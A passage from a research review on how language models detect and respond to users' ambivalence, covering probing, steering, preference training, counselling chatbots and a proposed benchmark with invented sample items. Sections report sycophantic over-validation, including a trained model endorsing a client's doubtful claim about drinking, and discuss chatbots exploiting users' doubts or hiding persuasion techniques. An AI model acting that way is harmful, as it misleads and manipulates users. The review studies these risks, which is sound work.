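Jin's, Li's and Lubrano's teams all treated the user's own account as the ground truth. Most counselling and video datasets instead use a trained observer's label. A third option is to see what the person does later. Therapy research usually relies on self-report. According to *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy*, 10 of 12 studies linking patients' language to treatment outcomes measured those outcomes by asking the patients.

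*Self-report* is the most direct evidence of how someone feels, and the only kind that can reveal a feeling they never expressed. But people can report only what they are aware of and willing to admit, and a single rating, such as one on a readiness ruler, can hide ambivalence. Their answers also vary. In the AttuneBench pilot, one reader had been the user in one of the seven conversations weeks earlier. Asked to predict their own earlier answers, they got about 80% of the yes/no questions right but failed to reproduce their rating of how well the chatbot had suited them.

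*An observer's label* records what the text expresses to a trained reader. Observers can notice a conflict that the speaker doesn't mention when asked, such as when someone repeatedly praises exercise but always adds an excuse for not doing it. They can't label a feeling that left no trace in the text, and they may read conflict into a "but" that expresses none. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that agreement between annotators depends on their own empathic accuracy and interpretations. Annotators who share a misconception can agree on a wrong label.

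*Later behaviour* is evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's account of a feeling, but it has many causes. Someone torn about joining a gym may join because a friend insists. Behaviour inside a chat is also hard to interpret. *BoRP* (2026) notes that a long session can mean the user is absorbed or confused, and that whether users come back is known too late to be much help.

The three sources can disagree without any of them being wrong:

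| The user's report | The observer's label | Later behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | Not torn | Either | The user didn't express the conflict |
| Not torn | Torn | Either | The user wasn't aware of the conflict or didn't admit it, or the observer read too much into the text |
| Ready | Ready | Doesn't start | An obstacle, a change of mind or an unexpressed doubt |
| Torn | Torn | Starts | The user acted despite mixed feelings |

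In the first row, a model that answers "not torn" has read the text as well as the observer did. Scoring it against the user's report would penalise it for missing something the text doesn't show. In the second row, neither label is clearly right, and a follow-up question about each side would be more useful than a vote. The last two rows show why behaviour is a poor test of whether someone is ambivalent now. It is a better test of whether a label has practical value, for instance whether people whom observers label "torn" are less likely to start exercising than those they label "ready".

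A small study of patients with eating disorders, *A preliminary study of motivational interviewing as a prelude to intensive treatment*, found a disagreement of this kind. Patients who had motivational interviewing were more likely to complete intensive treatment than those who had not, yet the two groups reported similar levels of motivation. The interviews may still have affected motivation. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and most patients had already started treatment when they filled in the questionnaires, which could have raised motivation in both groups. Motivation also changes constantly, according to the study, so a questionnaire captures only one moment.

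### Adding evidence

When a message doesn't contain enough evidence, a chatbot can ask for more. Suppose it gives the 100 people their answer about exercise and then asks, "What appeals to you about it, and what puts you off?" With invented numbers, the replies might divide like this:

| Reply | Ready | Torn | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't wait. Nothing puts me off." | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| "I'd have more energy, but I'd lose my evenings." | 4 | 26 | 4 |
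| "Nothing appeals to me. My doctor wants it." | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| "Not sure." | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The best reader now picks the most common state for each reply and correctly identifies the state of 34 + 26 + 13 + 5 = 78 people, up from 40. Some errors remain because a few people give polite or vague answers. The improvement comes entirely from the model having more text to read.

Sikes and Sreedharan found in their planning puzzles that models may not ask questions unless told to. Asking too often is also a problem. In one ThoughtTrace conversation, the chatbot ended every reply with a question. The user, who had anxiety, privately noted that it "always ask me questions", and then demanded to know why it wasn't offering solutions.

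Further turns can add evidence even without a direct question. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a model labelled what users were trying to do with each message, such as starting a task or correcting a mistake. Its agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.60 when it predicted the label before seeing the message and 0.82 when it could read the message. These labels describe explicit intent, which is probably easier to read from a message than mixed feelings are.

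Longer conversations don't always help models read a user's state. In AttuneBench, models did no better on conversations with more than six turns than on shorter ones. Their accuracy at judging how the chatbot had behaved fell slightly, from 87% in the first third of a conversation to 83% in the last. An extra turn is useful only if it bears on the user's state, and someone could ask ten more questions about resistance bands without revealing anything about whether they want to exercise.

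Background information about users also helps little. Lubrano and colleagues gave models the users' personality and mental health questionnaires, along with their mood before the conversation, but most models did not improve. When Li and colleagues told models the writers' age, gender and race, the gain was tiny. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that a model became slightly worse at predicting users' satisfaction when its prompt included their stated goal.

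Past conversations could be more useful than a general profile because they can contain evidence about the behaviour in question. If one of the 100 people told the chatbot last month that they had quit two gyms and missed having their evenings free, "torn" becomes a better guess than "ready". But the person may have changed their mind since, so the chatbot should check, for example by asking whether evenings are still a problem.

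## Recognising a state and responding to it

Bak and Chin's grades for chatbot replies could not show whether a chatbot had missed a user's ambivalence or had registered it and sent a plan anyway. This matters because a model that already registers ambivalence may need only a better instruction. One way to find out is to examine the model's internal activity just before it replies.

### Looking inside the model

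A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe gives the right answer for messages it was not trained on, the hidden state must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

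Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used probes to distinguish users who want something they made *recognised* as an achievement from users who want it *evaluated*. Each invented message began with a clause that indicated the user's wish, such as by expressing pride or asking for blunt criticism, and ended with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right, about the same as guessing. The probe got 100% right in all six models, which had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

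It also got 87–95% when the message only implied the wish, such as by saying the birdhouse was a birthday present or was for a portfolio. Word counts got 65% on those messages, so the wording revealed part of the answer.

Three of the six models often ignored the wish. The table shows how often they gave no unrequested feedback to people who wanted recognition:

| Model | By default | With steering |
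|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

*Steering* means adding a chosen list of numbers $v$ to the hidden state while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Kwon took $v$ from the weights of a probe at a layer where adding it changed the replies. In the three models that had often ignored the wish, steering clearly restored the intended behaviour.

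Kwon concludes that these models represent what the sender wants but don't always act on it. The probe results support the first claim well. The steering results are harder to interpret, because in the two smaller Qwen models the same steering also cut how often the models gave feedback to people who had asked for it, from about 80% of replies to about 10%. The steering may have made the models less likely to give feedback regardless of what the sender wanted. Kwon argues against this by showing that the steering direction is almost at right angles to a direction for offering feedback. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost at right angles.

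Telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%, but telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the score to 45%, apparently because this pushed the model towards helping. A developer who adds a similar line to make a chatbot more sensitive to ambivalence could make it worse.

Kwon did not test ambivalence. The nearest experiment compared people who wanted a difficulty heard with people who wanted it solved. The probe distinguished the two groups 71–86% of the time, but steering worked no better than adding random numbers of the same overall size. Testing ambivalence would also need a different design, because each person in Kwon's experiment wants one thing, whereas an ambivalent person has reasons on both sides. A single probe running from "against" to "for" would have the same drawback as a single rating scale.

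### From a mental state to what comes next

Acting on a person's state requires some idea of what follows from it. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, tested this with short excerpts from AnnoMI's counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and attempts at persuasion. In one task, models read an excerpt and chose which of four descriptions matched a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. In the other, they received only the correct descriptions, without the excerpt, and chose which of four continuations had really come next. The table gives results for five of the 14 models on the counselling sessions, where guessing would score 25%:

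| Model | Inferring the state | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 6% |

Yadav and colleagues describe most models as able to infer mental states but unable to use them. That inability alone would not explain GPT-4.1's forecasting score, which was below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must have strongly favoured the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote those options, and a neatly written continuation may fit a client's written profile better than what the real client said next. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated dialogue, GPT-5 scored 95%. The original questions are still answerable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 in a sample right and a second expert got 16.

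The scores for inferring states may overstate the models' ability. GPT-4o also wrote those descriptions, and other models may find its interpretation of a conversation easy to recognise. Crowd workers scored only 24–32% on this task, perhaps because they weren't concentrating, as Yadav and colleagues believe, or because the task isn't a natural test of understanding people.

The forecasting task is also unrealistically hard for a chatbot, because it withholds dialogue that a chatbot would normally see. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers restored that dialogue. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, was good at inference without being poor at forecasting.

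### Two ways to fail a resistant client

Predicting what a client will say is a different task from replying to them. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested replies by having models write the counsellor's next turn at 452 points in AnnoMI where a client had just voiced sustain talk. Motivational interviewing recommends *rolling with resistance*, which means accepting the client's position without arguing while keeping the possible change in view.

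A separate model judged each reply on two scales from 0 to 3. *Goal persistence* measures whether the reply stays focused on the change, and *relational attunement* measures whether it respects the client's position and right to decide. A score of 2 or more counts as high. The replies in the table are invented answers to a client who says, "I can't face exercising after work."

| Type of reply | Goal persistence | Attunement | Example |
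|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | High | High | "You're worn out by then. Is any time of day easier?" |
| Confrontation | High | Low | "Everyone's tired. You need to do it anyway." |
| Capitulation | Low | High | "You're exhausted by evening, so let's forget about exercise." |
| Collapse | Low | Low | "That sounds hard." |

Before any training, the models mostly failed by confronting clients:

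| Model | Rolled with resistance | Confronted | Capitulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 24% | 7% |

These confrontations are poor evidence that the models missed the resistance. When a client said that five or six beers were spread over a whole evening, Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking. This reply addresses the client's argument, so the model had evidently processed it.

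The percentages also depend on the models' sampling settings. Chen and colleagues used a setting that makes replies more varied, which exposes more failures. When Qwen3 always produced the most likely next word, it rolled with resistance in 85% of the test cases.

### What happened when researchers punished confrontation

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model against one failure would teach it the right response or push it into the opposite failure. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same context $x$, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. The training minimises

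$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The worse replies were all confrontations in one version, all capitulations in another, and an equal mix of the two in a third.

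A third model then compared the new replies with the untrained model's at 142 of the 452 points, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The table shows how often the new version of Qwen3 won, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| Trained against both failures | 42% | 58% |
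| Trained against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Trained to imitate good replies | 35% | 52% |
| One added sentence in the prompt | 45% | 81% |

Training against confrontation made Qwen3 more respectful but also more likely to drop the goal. Goal persistence fell by about the same amount in the other two models, to 38% and 39%. Attunement improved slightly in Llama (55%) but not detectably in Qwen2.5 (51%). Training against capitulation had little effect because the models already rarely capitulated.

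One example of the loss is Qwen3's reply, after training, to the client with the five or six beers. Qwen3 called the client's remark a good point and agreed that how the drinking happens matters more than the total. This reply is worse than the original because it endorses a doubtful claim about alcohol.

The prompt did much better on attunement. The added sentence told the untrained Qwen3 to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Chen and colleagues say this did not significantly reduce goal persistence, and conclude that the loss comes from the training method, not from respecting clients. Their evidence for this is weak. The uncertainty range for the prompt's 45% runs from 37% to 53%, so the true loss could be zero or as large as the loss from training. The version trained only to imitate good replies lost the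 most goal persistence, although its training did not penalise confrontation.

A small loss of goal persistence may not be bad. The untrained Qwen3 averaged 2.92 out of 3, so almost any change would lower its score. When answering sustain talk, human counsellors averaged 1.66 in AnnoMI's good sessions and 1.95 in its bad ones. Different models may have judged the human and machine replies, but the good counsellors didn't steer every reply back to the goal. Chen and colleagues also point out that a reply that looks like capitulation on its own may be a sensible concession within the whole session.

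Human coders had trouble applying the scales. Three people with two years of counselling training rated 96 replies, and their average agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for goal persistence. The group's kappa was 0.11 when classifying replies into the four types. Two of the coders agreed fairly well with each other (0.52), while the third gave pushy replies high marks for goal persistence. Chen and colleagues think the third coder confused persistence with pushiness. But they told the judging model that a reply that lectures the client can still get the top score, so the third coder's reading is defensible.

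The judging model's ratings agreed moderately with the coders' combined ratings (0.38 and 0.54). When it compared two replies, its choice matched the human majority's on 76% of decided pairs for goal persistence and 71% for attunement. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single reply's score.

The large gain from one sentence suggests that much of the original problem was in how Qwen3 responded. However, the sentence also stated that the client was resisting, so the experiment can't show that the model would have recognised resistance by itself.

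### A counsellor built for ambivalent people

CounselLLM's designers assumed that every user is ambivalent, so the model does not have to recognise ambivalence. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* describes how Bak, Chin and two colleagues built CounselLLM from Llama-3-8B with a long prompt and no further training. The prompt contains a counsellor's persona, information about diet and motivational interviewing, and 20 excerpts from real counselling with people in the contemplation stage.

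The researchers compared CounselLLM's replies to 27 written scenarios with those of two human counsellors. CounselLLM more often praised people's strengths and asked them to consider the negative consequences of their current diet and how the diet fitted their values. Its persona included an instruction to raise negative consequences. It is less clear whether this is better counselling, because the researchers counted how many kinds of reflection a reply prompted and did not assess whether an ambivalent person would welcome them.

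A user study provides more direct evidence. The researchers recruited 26 adults who expected to improve their diet within six months but not within 30 days, and they describe 24 of them. Each person talked for about ten minutes with CounselLLM and about ten minutes with Llama-3-8B given a plain prompt. Their stated intention to change immediately, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose after both conversations and rose significantly more after CounselLLM. Their knowledge and their views of the risks, benefits and barriers did not detectably change.

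The two groups also differed in what they said during the conversations. In the last third, users of CounselLLM made 19 statements of commitment and no longer argued against change, while users of the plain version still did (20 instances of sustain talk). One participant said that a question about whether their sugar addiction fitted the person they wanted to be was uncomfortable but made them take it more seriously.

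These results are promising, but the researchers watched the conversations through screen sharing and measured intentions straight afterwards, when participants may have wanted to seem motivated. Nobody checked what they ate later. Participants also complained that the plain version wrote long paragraphs and asked few questions, so shorter replies might account for some of the difference. The researchers coded ambivalence as "neutral", so it is impossible to tell how many people resolved their ambivalence and how many stopped mentioning it.

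### Models that score better than a psychiatrist

Larger models can produce very good motivational interviewing by the usual measures. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 96 transcripts written for the study, then tested the best three on 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients in India. The models replaced the counsellor's lines one at a time, while the clients' lines stayed the same.

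All ten models were at least fairly competent on a standard system for coding counsellors' speech. In the real sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first 26 times and the psychiatrist seven times. At least 96% of the models' reflections were *complex*, meaning they added something to what the client had said, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. Two other psychiatrists who tried to tell human from machine in the written transcripts were right only 56% of the time.

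Jha and colleagues warn that the scoring may favour the models, because an elaborate reflection always earns credit and a counsellor's well-timed "yeah" earns none. The psychiatrist's typical turn in the real sessions was seven words long, while the models' were 27 to 46. Patients might find it exhausting to hear a complex reflection after every remark.

The fixed client lines are a bigger limitation, because the next line of the transcript stayed the same even if a model's reply would have annoyed the client or ended the conversation. Each model also saw the human counsellor's earlier turns instead of its own, so it always continued a conversation that an expert had kept on course.

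### Does this carry over to ordinary chat?

Jha and colleagues' prompt is several pages long. It explains change talk and sustain talk, recommends reflections that capture both sides of ambivalence, and includes a scenario from which the model can identify the behaviour to change. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for a training plan supplies none of this. The benchmark therefore shows that models can respond well to ambivalence when someone has told them to expect it. This makes lack of skill a less likely explanation for poor replies in ordinary chat.

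It gives little evidence of what models do by default. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, held 45-minute conversations with actors and scored only 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on the two main ratings. The model and the format also differed, so the prompt may not fully explain the low scores.

A counselling prompt also affects a model's responses, as well as its sensitivity. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that models were more soothing when told to act as either a friend or a therapist. The friend prompt made them endorse users' views of a situation more and reframe those views less, while the therapist prompt did the reverse. A majority vote of ordinary raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is handling mixed feelings well.

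Many people don't want a counsellor. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) observes that people type single words to a chatbot or change the subject without explanation, and that they don't all expect a human response. It also argues that health chatbots should ask clarifying questions, since a layperson may not know which details matter. A chatbot could reasonably give the exercise figure, ask one question and drop the matter if the user ignores the question.

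Even in therapy, work on motivation is not always appropriate. The guide in *Move by Move* (2026), a study of how models conduct psychotherapy, recommends such work when a client is ambivalent or not yet committed. It advises against it when the client mainly needs understanding or is ready to plan concrete steps. A model that always follows a motivational counselling prompt will get the latter cases wrong, however skilled its replies are.

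### Reading in a need that isn't there

A chatbot can also respond to a state the user isn't in. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that this contributes to *sycophancy*, models' tendency to affirm users too much. They asked models to write down the three most likely accounts of who a user was and what they wanted. For questions about personal dilemmas, the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers was "seeking validation".

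Cheng and colleagues then asked people what kind of support they would expect. For 48 statements written to hint at a wish for reassurance, 94% of answers were comfort or reassurance when the statement was addressed to a person, compared with 58% when it was addressed to an AI. For questions from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 68% for a person and 54% for an AI. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between humans and don't adjust for what people want from a machine.

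This is plausible, although the survey questions differed in more than the addressee. One group imagined asking an AI and said what they would expect, while the other judged what someone else was seeking. Even with an AI, over half the answers were comfort or reassurance. It is therefore often right to assume that users want validation, but a mistake to assume it of nearly everyone.

Cheng and colleagues also used probes and steering on two Llama models. Strengthening the direction for "this user wants validation" made the replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Unlike in Kwon's experiment with support and help, changing what the models appeared to assume changed their replies.

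However, a model does not always respond in line with what it assumes a user wants. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained a version of Qwen3-32B on documents that describe users of AI as exploitative. It assumed more often than the other versions that people wanted validation, but its replies were the least validating.

Asking a model for its assumptions can also change its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that replies could become more sycophantic when the model first had to score what the user wanted. A researcher who asks a model to name a user's motivational state and then grades its next reply may therefore be grading a reply that the first question altered.

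The equivalent mistake with ambivalence would be answering "How much should I exercise?" with "It sounds as though part of you isn't sure." The person who starts on Monday would rightly find this odd, and exploring doubts they don't have could weaken their resolve. Such mistakes will be common if few users are ambivalent. Suppose 10 of 100 users are ambivalent, and a model flags 80% of them and 20% of the others. It flags 8 people correctly and 18 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are not ambivalent. A brief question would do those 18 people little harm, but a counselling session would waste their time.

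### Could a chatbot exploit ambivalence?

Suppose a gym's chatbot detects that a visitor is wavering about an annual membership. It could help the person decide, or it could offer a discount that expires in ten minutes. Identifying the visitor's doubts more accurately would help it time the offer and choose the most persuasive argument. Yadav and colleagues themselves warn that models that can map and predict people's mental states could help to manipulate vulnerable groups.

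People may not notice that a chatbot is influencing them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats manipulation as an infringement of a person's capacity to govern themselves, and notes that detailed profiles allow influence that people can't easily notice or contest. A prompt in *MIThinker* (2026) tells a model to use motivational interviewing to change the client's behaviour, and says that the techniques "should NEVER be mentioned to the user". This may only be to keep the conversation natural, as human counsellors don't announce each technique either. But a client who doesn't know that the chatbot is trying to change their behaviour can't object to it.

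A language model's advice could have considerable influence. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on serious decisions that were hard to reverse. Following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being two to three weeks later.

The usual reply is that a chatbot should ask openly and leave the choice to the user. It can ask, "Are you still deciding whether to join?" rather than silently infer that the visitor is torn. The visitor then knows what the chatbot is responding to and can correct it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists similar safeguards: developers should prevent personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, encourage users to choose among meaningful alternatives, and tell them when a reply is meant to influence their decision.

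This reply addresses hidden inference but works less well against a system with bad aims. A user who honestly answers "What puts you off?" gives the gym's chatbot the exact objection to attack. Zheng and colleagues also found that people check an assistant's answers less carefully after it has asked them questions, which is another reason for caution. Nor can a call for openness stop a company from hiding what its chatbot does when hiding it is profitable.

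Chen and colleagues note that persistence is legitimate in motivational interviewing because the client chose the goal. Someone who came to a counsellor for help drinking less has given the counsellor some permission to keep returning to the subject. The gym's visitor has not, so the chatbot should be as willing to explore reasons for not joining as reasons for joining, and should accept "no" as an answer.

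Users would still face pressure if chatbots couldn't recognise ambivalence. The gym could show every visitor the expiring discount, and a model that argues with a reluctant client can push them without malicious intent. A chatbot that recognises when a user is wavering at least has the information it needs to stop pushing.

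## Designing a benchmark for ambivalence in conversational text

No benchmark seems to test whether language models can recognise ambivalence in what people type to a chatbot. Tests based on stages of change come close, but they treat ambivalence as part of a broader category. For example, the long prompt tested by Luo and colleagues describes people in the contemplation stage as "ambivalent and mixed about change", so a model can get the label right without saying what the person is torn about. Other researchers have labelled ambivalence, or something like it, in therapy sessions, social media posts and political speeches. A benchmark could take several parts of its design from their work.

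### Existing labels for mixed feelings

The most direct scheme is the Ambivalence Coding System, which psychologists use on therapy sessions. Coders look for moments when a client moves away from the problem that brought them to therapy, and mark ambivalence if the client immediately returns to it. *Ambivalence Predicts Symptomatology in Cognitive-Behavioral and Narrative Therapies* (Braga, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a submissive client who resolves to express their feelings to someone, then adds that they are afraid of feeling guilty and ridiculous afterwards.

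Braga and colleagues applied the scheme to all 305 sessions of 16 people treated for depression. At first, clients who later recovered retreated after 17% of these moments, about as often as clients who didn't improve (16%). By the last session, the figures were 4% and 11%. More retreats in one session also predicted worse symptoms at the next. This suggests the label captures something important, although the sample was small.

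Coders agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.94. The narrow rule probably helped, because they only had to decide whether a retreat came straight after a moment identified in earlier coding. The rule would miss a chat user who gives a reason against something in one message and a reason for it five messages later. It also requires knowing which direction counts as improvement, and there is no such direction when someone is choosing between two jobs.

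Vaccine datasets use similar labels for different states, and none of the labels below separates people who are torn from people who lack information. *VaxxHesitancy* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) sorts 3,101 tweets into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, hesitant and irrelevant. It counts people as hesitant if they intend to delay or refuse vaccination themselves, and as anti-vaccine if they try to persuade others to refuse, so one of its examples of hesitancy contains the words "absolutely no". In *From Pro, Anti to Informative and Hesitant* (2024), hesitant tweets express uncertainty or scepticism. *Categorizing Vaccine Confidence With a Transformer-Based Machine Learning Model* (Kummervold, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the label "ambiguous" for posts that express indecision and for posts that express both approval and disapproval.

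Datasets of political text have similar labels. *The ParlaSent Multilingual Training Dataset for Sentiment Identification in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2023) puts sentences with mixed sentiment in the same category as sentences with unclear sentiment. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) has a separate label for speech that both supports and opposes solidarity with migrants. Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.78 on solidarity and 0.62 on opposition to it, but only 0.04 on the mixed label. The better models scored between 0.32 and 0.48 on the mixed label. These low scores are partly because the label is rare. But a model that can identify each side may still fail to recognise that both are present, which is a reason to ask about each side separately.

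In *Identifying Key Target Audiences for Public Health Campaigns*, Chu, Colditz and colleagues (2019) had two coders judge whether each of about 5,000 tweets was positive about smoking hookah, a water pipe for tobacco, and then whether it was negative. The kappas were 0.78 for the positive judgement and 0.75 for the negative one, so trained people can agree fairly well on each side of an attitude, at least in short texts about a single subject.

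### Rating each message

A benchmark for chat could build on this by having annotators do five things for each message from the user:

1. Name the object, meaning the behaviour or choice that the user's attitude is about.
2. Rate the user's reasons for it and reasons against it separately, from 0 to 4.
3. Rate how settled the user's goal is, also from 0 to 4.
4. Mark the words that support each rating.
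5. Answer "cannot tell" wherever the text gives no evidence.

Nobody has tested the proposed combination, but most of its parts are established practice. Psychologists have long measured ambivalence with two ratings. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 mental health competition in which systems had to rate the healthy and unhealthy states of mind in the same Reddit post separately, from 1 to 5. The previous year's competition involved finding the sentences that were evidence of each state, according to *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025). *Understanding the vaccine stance of Italian tweets and addressing language changes* uses separate labels for "ambiguous" and "indiscernible" tweets. Rating how settled a goal is has no obvious precedent, so that part needs the most careful trial.

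The scales could work like this:

| Rating | Reasons for or against | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user has none | No idea what they want |
| 1 | Slight | A vague wish, or going back and forth |
| 2 | Moderate | Leaning one way |
| 3 | Strong | Nearly decided |
| 4 | Very strong | Decided |
| Cannot tell | No evidence in the text | No evidence in the text |

Annotators should give a 0 only if the text shows that the user has no reasons against what they are considering, for instance because they answered "Nothing" when asked what puts them off. If the subject hasn't come up, annotators should answer "cannot tell". A rating carries over until the user writes something that changes it. Annotators should see only the conversation up to the current message, as a chatbot would.

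Suppose a user talks to a chatbot about a job offer. The chatbot answers each message, and early on asks why the user wants to know about notice periods and how they feel about the offer. A question mark means "cannot tell".

| User's message | Object | For | Against | Goal | Words marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "What's a normal notice period?" | ? | ? | ? | ? | None |
| 2. "I've been offered a job in Leeds. It pays £6,000 more." | Taking the job | 2 | ? | ? | "pays £6,000 more" |
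| 3. "I'd love the work, but I'd hate to leave Mum on her own. I keep changing my mind." | Taking the job | 3 | 3 | 1 | "love the work"; "hate to leave Mum"; "keep changing my mind" |
| 4. "Can you draft an email accepting it?" | Taking the job | 3 | 3 | 3 | "accepting it", and the reasons in message 3 |
| 5. "I should ask for moving costs too, but I hate haggling." | Asking for moving costs | 2 | 3 | ? | "should ask"; "hate haggling" |
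| 6. "My sister's moving in with Mum, so I've said yes!" | Taking the job | 3 | 1 | 4 | "sister's moving in"; "said yes" |

Message 4 would look like a firm decision to anyone who hadn't read message 3. The user might be ready to accept, or might want to see how the email feels before deciding, so some annotators could reasonably rate the goal 2 and others 4. In message 5 the mixed feelings are about haggling, but an annotator who didn't note what they were about might count them as further doubts about the job. By message 6 the main reason against the job has gone. The rating is 1 because the user might still miss their mother, but 0 would also be defensible.

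The goal rating helps separate ambivalence from an unformed goal. Among people with a low goal rating, those with strong reasons on both sides are torn, while those with few reasons either way may not know yet what they want. A person can also have strong reasons on both sides and a goal rating of 4, like someone who has booked a gym induction and dreads it.

For tests that need a yes-or-no answer, researchers could count a user as ambivalent when both ratings are at least 2. By that rule, the user is ambivalent about the job in messages 3 and 4 and about asking for moving costs in message 5. The cut-off is arbitrary, so researchers should check whether a different one changes the results. They could also apply the Griffin index to the two ratings.

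The main risk is that annotators can't use five levels reliably. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code no longer rates the strength of clients' statements for this reason. If a pilot study finds the same problem, three levels ("none", "some" and "strong") may be enough.

### Same request, different history

Researchers can test whether a model uses evidence about a user's state by keeping the final request the same and changing only what came before it. Research on users who wanted either recognition or evaluation of something they had made used a similar design, but nobody seems to have applied it to ambivalence. In these invented items, every user ends with "Can you help me write my application for the master's?"

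| Earlier message | What it shows | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd love to do it, but I can't face more debt." | Ambivalence | 3 | 3 |
| "I've wanted this for years. Nothing's putting me off, but I still need a reference." | Ready to act | 4 | 0 |
| "My parents suggested it. I honestly don't mind either way." | Indifference | 0 | 0 |
| "I've no opinion yet. I don't even know what the course covers." | Lack of information | ? | ? |
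| "I used to think degrees were a waste of money. I don't any more, and I can't wait." | A change of mind | 4 | 0 |
| "Is the deadline this Friday?" | No evidence | ? | ? |

The word "but" appears in two of the messages, only one of which is ambivalent, so that a model can't do well just by looking for the word. Before using a set of items, researchers should check that a simple word-counting program can't tell the ambivalent ones from the rest.

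Items without evidence test whether a model answers "cannot tell" when it should, which is different from answering "neutral". *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) makes the same point about stance detection, the task of identifying a writer's position on something, where the label "neither" may mean only that the text doesn't reveal the position.

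People also find it hard to judge whether a text gives any evidence of the writer's stance. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets, has the usual labels "favour", "against" and "none". Of the annotators' disagreements about stance, 66% were between "none" and one of the other two labels. A benchmark should therefore include some items where nearly all readers agree that nothing can be inferred, and keep these separate from borderline cases.

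Most existing data on motivation is about health, so a benchmark also needs items about jobs, relationships and study. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses 5,728 posts that could supply some of these, taken from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men or women. Each post describes a real dilemma and has two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. The posts would still need new labels, because a listed drawback may not matter much to the writer. Ambivalence is also easier to recognise in these posts than in ordinary chat, since people who ask strangers for advice usually explain what they are torn between.

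*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) has some useful ideas for testing replies. In one of its test messages, a user choosing between a place on a graduate programme abroad and their current job writes, "I am begging you to make this decision". The ambivalence is obvious, so the item is a weak test of recognition, but it does test whether a model can help an exhausted person compare the options without taking the decision away from them.

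### Real conversations or simulated clients?

A large advantage of simulated clients is that researchers can know exactly what evidence a model has seen. Zhu and colleagues built their simulated smokers from 83 profiles of real people who had talked to a counselling chatbot. Each profile lists the person's motivations for quitting separately from the barriers. At the start of a conversation, both lists are hidden even from the model that plays the smoker. A controller releases at most one item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for that kind of information. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds of information at once gets nothing new.

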